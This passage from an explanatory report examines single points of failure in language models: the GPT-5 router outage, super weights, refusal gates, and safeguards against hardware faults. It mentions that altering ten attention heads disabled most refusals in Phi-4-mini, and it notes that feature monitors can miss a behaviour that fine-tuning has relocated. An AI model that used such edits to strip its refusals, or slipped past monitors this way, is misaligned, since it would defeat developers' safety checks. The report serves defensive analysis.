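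Both companies used their own staff for these interventions. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, but mainly by studying its behaviour. No outside group appears to have published a replication of the internal experiments on either model.

These experiments also had a different purpose and altered directions or features instead of single components, so they don't show whether one head or weight controls the behaviour. No system card from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a systematic search for single points of failure. A developer could have done one privately, but outsiders can't tell.

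### The GPT-5 router failure

The closest public example of a failed gate is the router in OpenAI's GPT-5, which sits outside the neural networks that write the answers. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had been out of action for part of launch day and that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

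Both models presumably still worked, but the system was no longer choosing properly between them. Testing each model separately would not have revealed the fault. Altman explained the failure only briefly and without a technical report, so it isn't clear how many users it affected or how badly.

The router was also much easier to diagnose than a gate inside a network would be, because OpenAI's engineers had built it as a separate part and knew what it was supposed to do. If a few attention heads stopped activating a model's reasoning, users might notice the same drop in quality, but the engineers would first have to discover that those heads controlled it.

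### Whether concentration makes a model safer

A compact mechanism is easier to monitor. In GPT-4o, for example, monitoring the toxic persona feature revealed a problem before the main test detected any misaligned answers. A compact mechanism can also be easier to repair. An engineer who knows the coordinates of a super weight can compare its value with the original and restore it, which would be much harder if the same function were spread across thousands of unknown weights.

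Less damage is needed to break a model that relies on a small component. How dangerous this is depends on whether anyone would notice the damage. A model that loses a super weight writes gibberish, so even a quick test would probably stop a company from releasing it. A model that lost a gate for refusal could still write well and answer general questions correctly. Altering ten attention heads was enough to stop most refusals in Phi-4-mini, and a company that didn't test refusals might not discover such a change until users did.

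The best-established single points of failure are therefore probably the ones companies are most likely to catch. Exceptions include the super experts in DeepSeek-R1. Without them, the model could no longer solve difficult problems, but its perplexity gave little sign of this.

Monitoring one feature also creates a new weak point. If fine-tuning moves a behaviour to another part of the model, the monitor may still show nothing wrong.

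### Tests of the proposed safeguards

Researchers have tested safeguards against hardware faults more thoroughly than those for behavioural gates. Liu and Chen's method rotates the vector entering a layer so that an outlier's value spreads across many channels. It applies the matching rotation to the weights, so the layer's output stays the same apart from rounding. A value of 6 spread evenly over 768 channels becomes about 0.22 in each, which is close to the ordinary range.

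No protected model collapsed in 1,000-trial experiments with random faults, which rules out failure rates above about 0.3% under the test conditions. The protection method added less than 0.6% to storage in four representative models, but made them 5% to 14% slower at reading a prompt and up to 10% slower at producing each token. It protects only the main weight matrices, not the normalisation weights or the scales used for rounding.

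*SANAI* (2026) describes another approach, embedding an error-correcting code in the weights. When at least 1% of bits were wrong, unprotected models did no better than guessing. With the code, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 83.8% on easy science questions when 6% of bits were wrong. This is a severe test, since even 1% is more than 30 times the error rate that Liu and Chen used.

Ma and colleagues tried to detect faults during training by adding checksums to matrix calculations, but these didn't reliably detect errors. Xia and colleagues instead calculate the queries and keys twice and compare the results. They also monitor the size of the residual stream to detect other faults. In tests on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, these checks and a related safeguard for gradients kept training close to normal and increased running time by 1.7% to 6.8%.

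The proposed safeguards for components inside the network have weaker evidence:

- **Redundant detectors.** Some models develop backups for refusal during training, but nobody seems to have deliberately trained a model with two independent gates and tested whether refusal survives the loss of one. Two gates could also fail together if both depended on the same massive activation. A separate classifier that checks requests or answers would be more independent, because damage to the main model wouldn't affect it.
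- **Regression tests.** These repeat the same tests after every compression or fine-tune. The pruning results show why each adapted version needs its own tests, because the original model passed while two of its descendants failed. The tests also need to include long reasoning and refusals as well as perplexity. But there seems to be no experiment in which researchers damaged a known gate and checked whether a company's usual tests would catch it.
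- **Published coordinates.** Apple has published the locations of super weights in nine models, the newest from July 2024. Engineers can use the list to check that compression hasn't altered them. Publishing the list probably gives little help to someone who wants to damage a model, since anyone with the weights can find them with a single prompt. No equivalent list exists for behavioural gates.

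Architectural changes such as gated attention could eliminate some weak points, but researchers have not yet tested this by removing weights.
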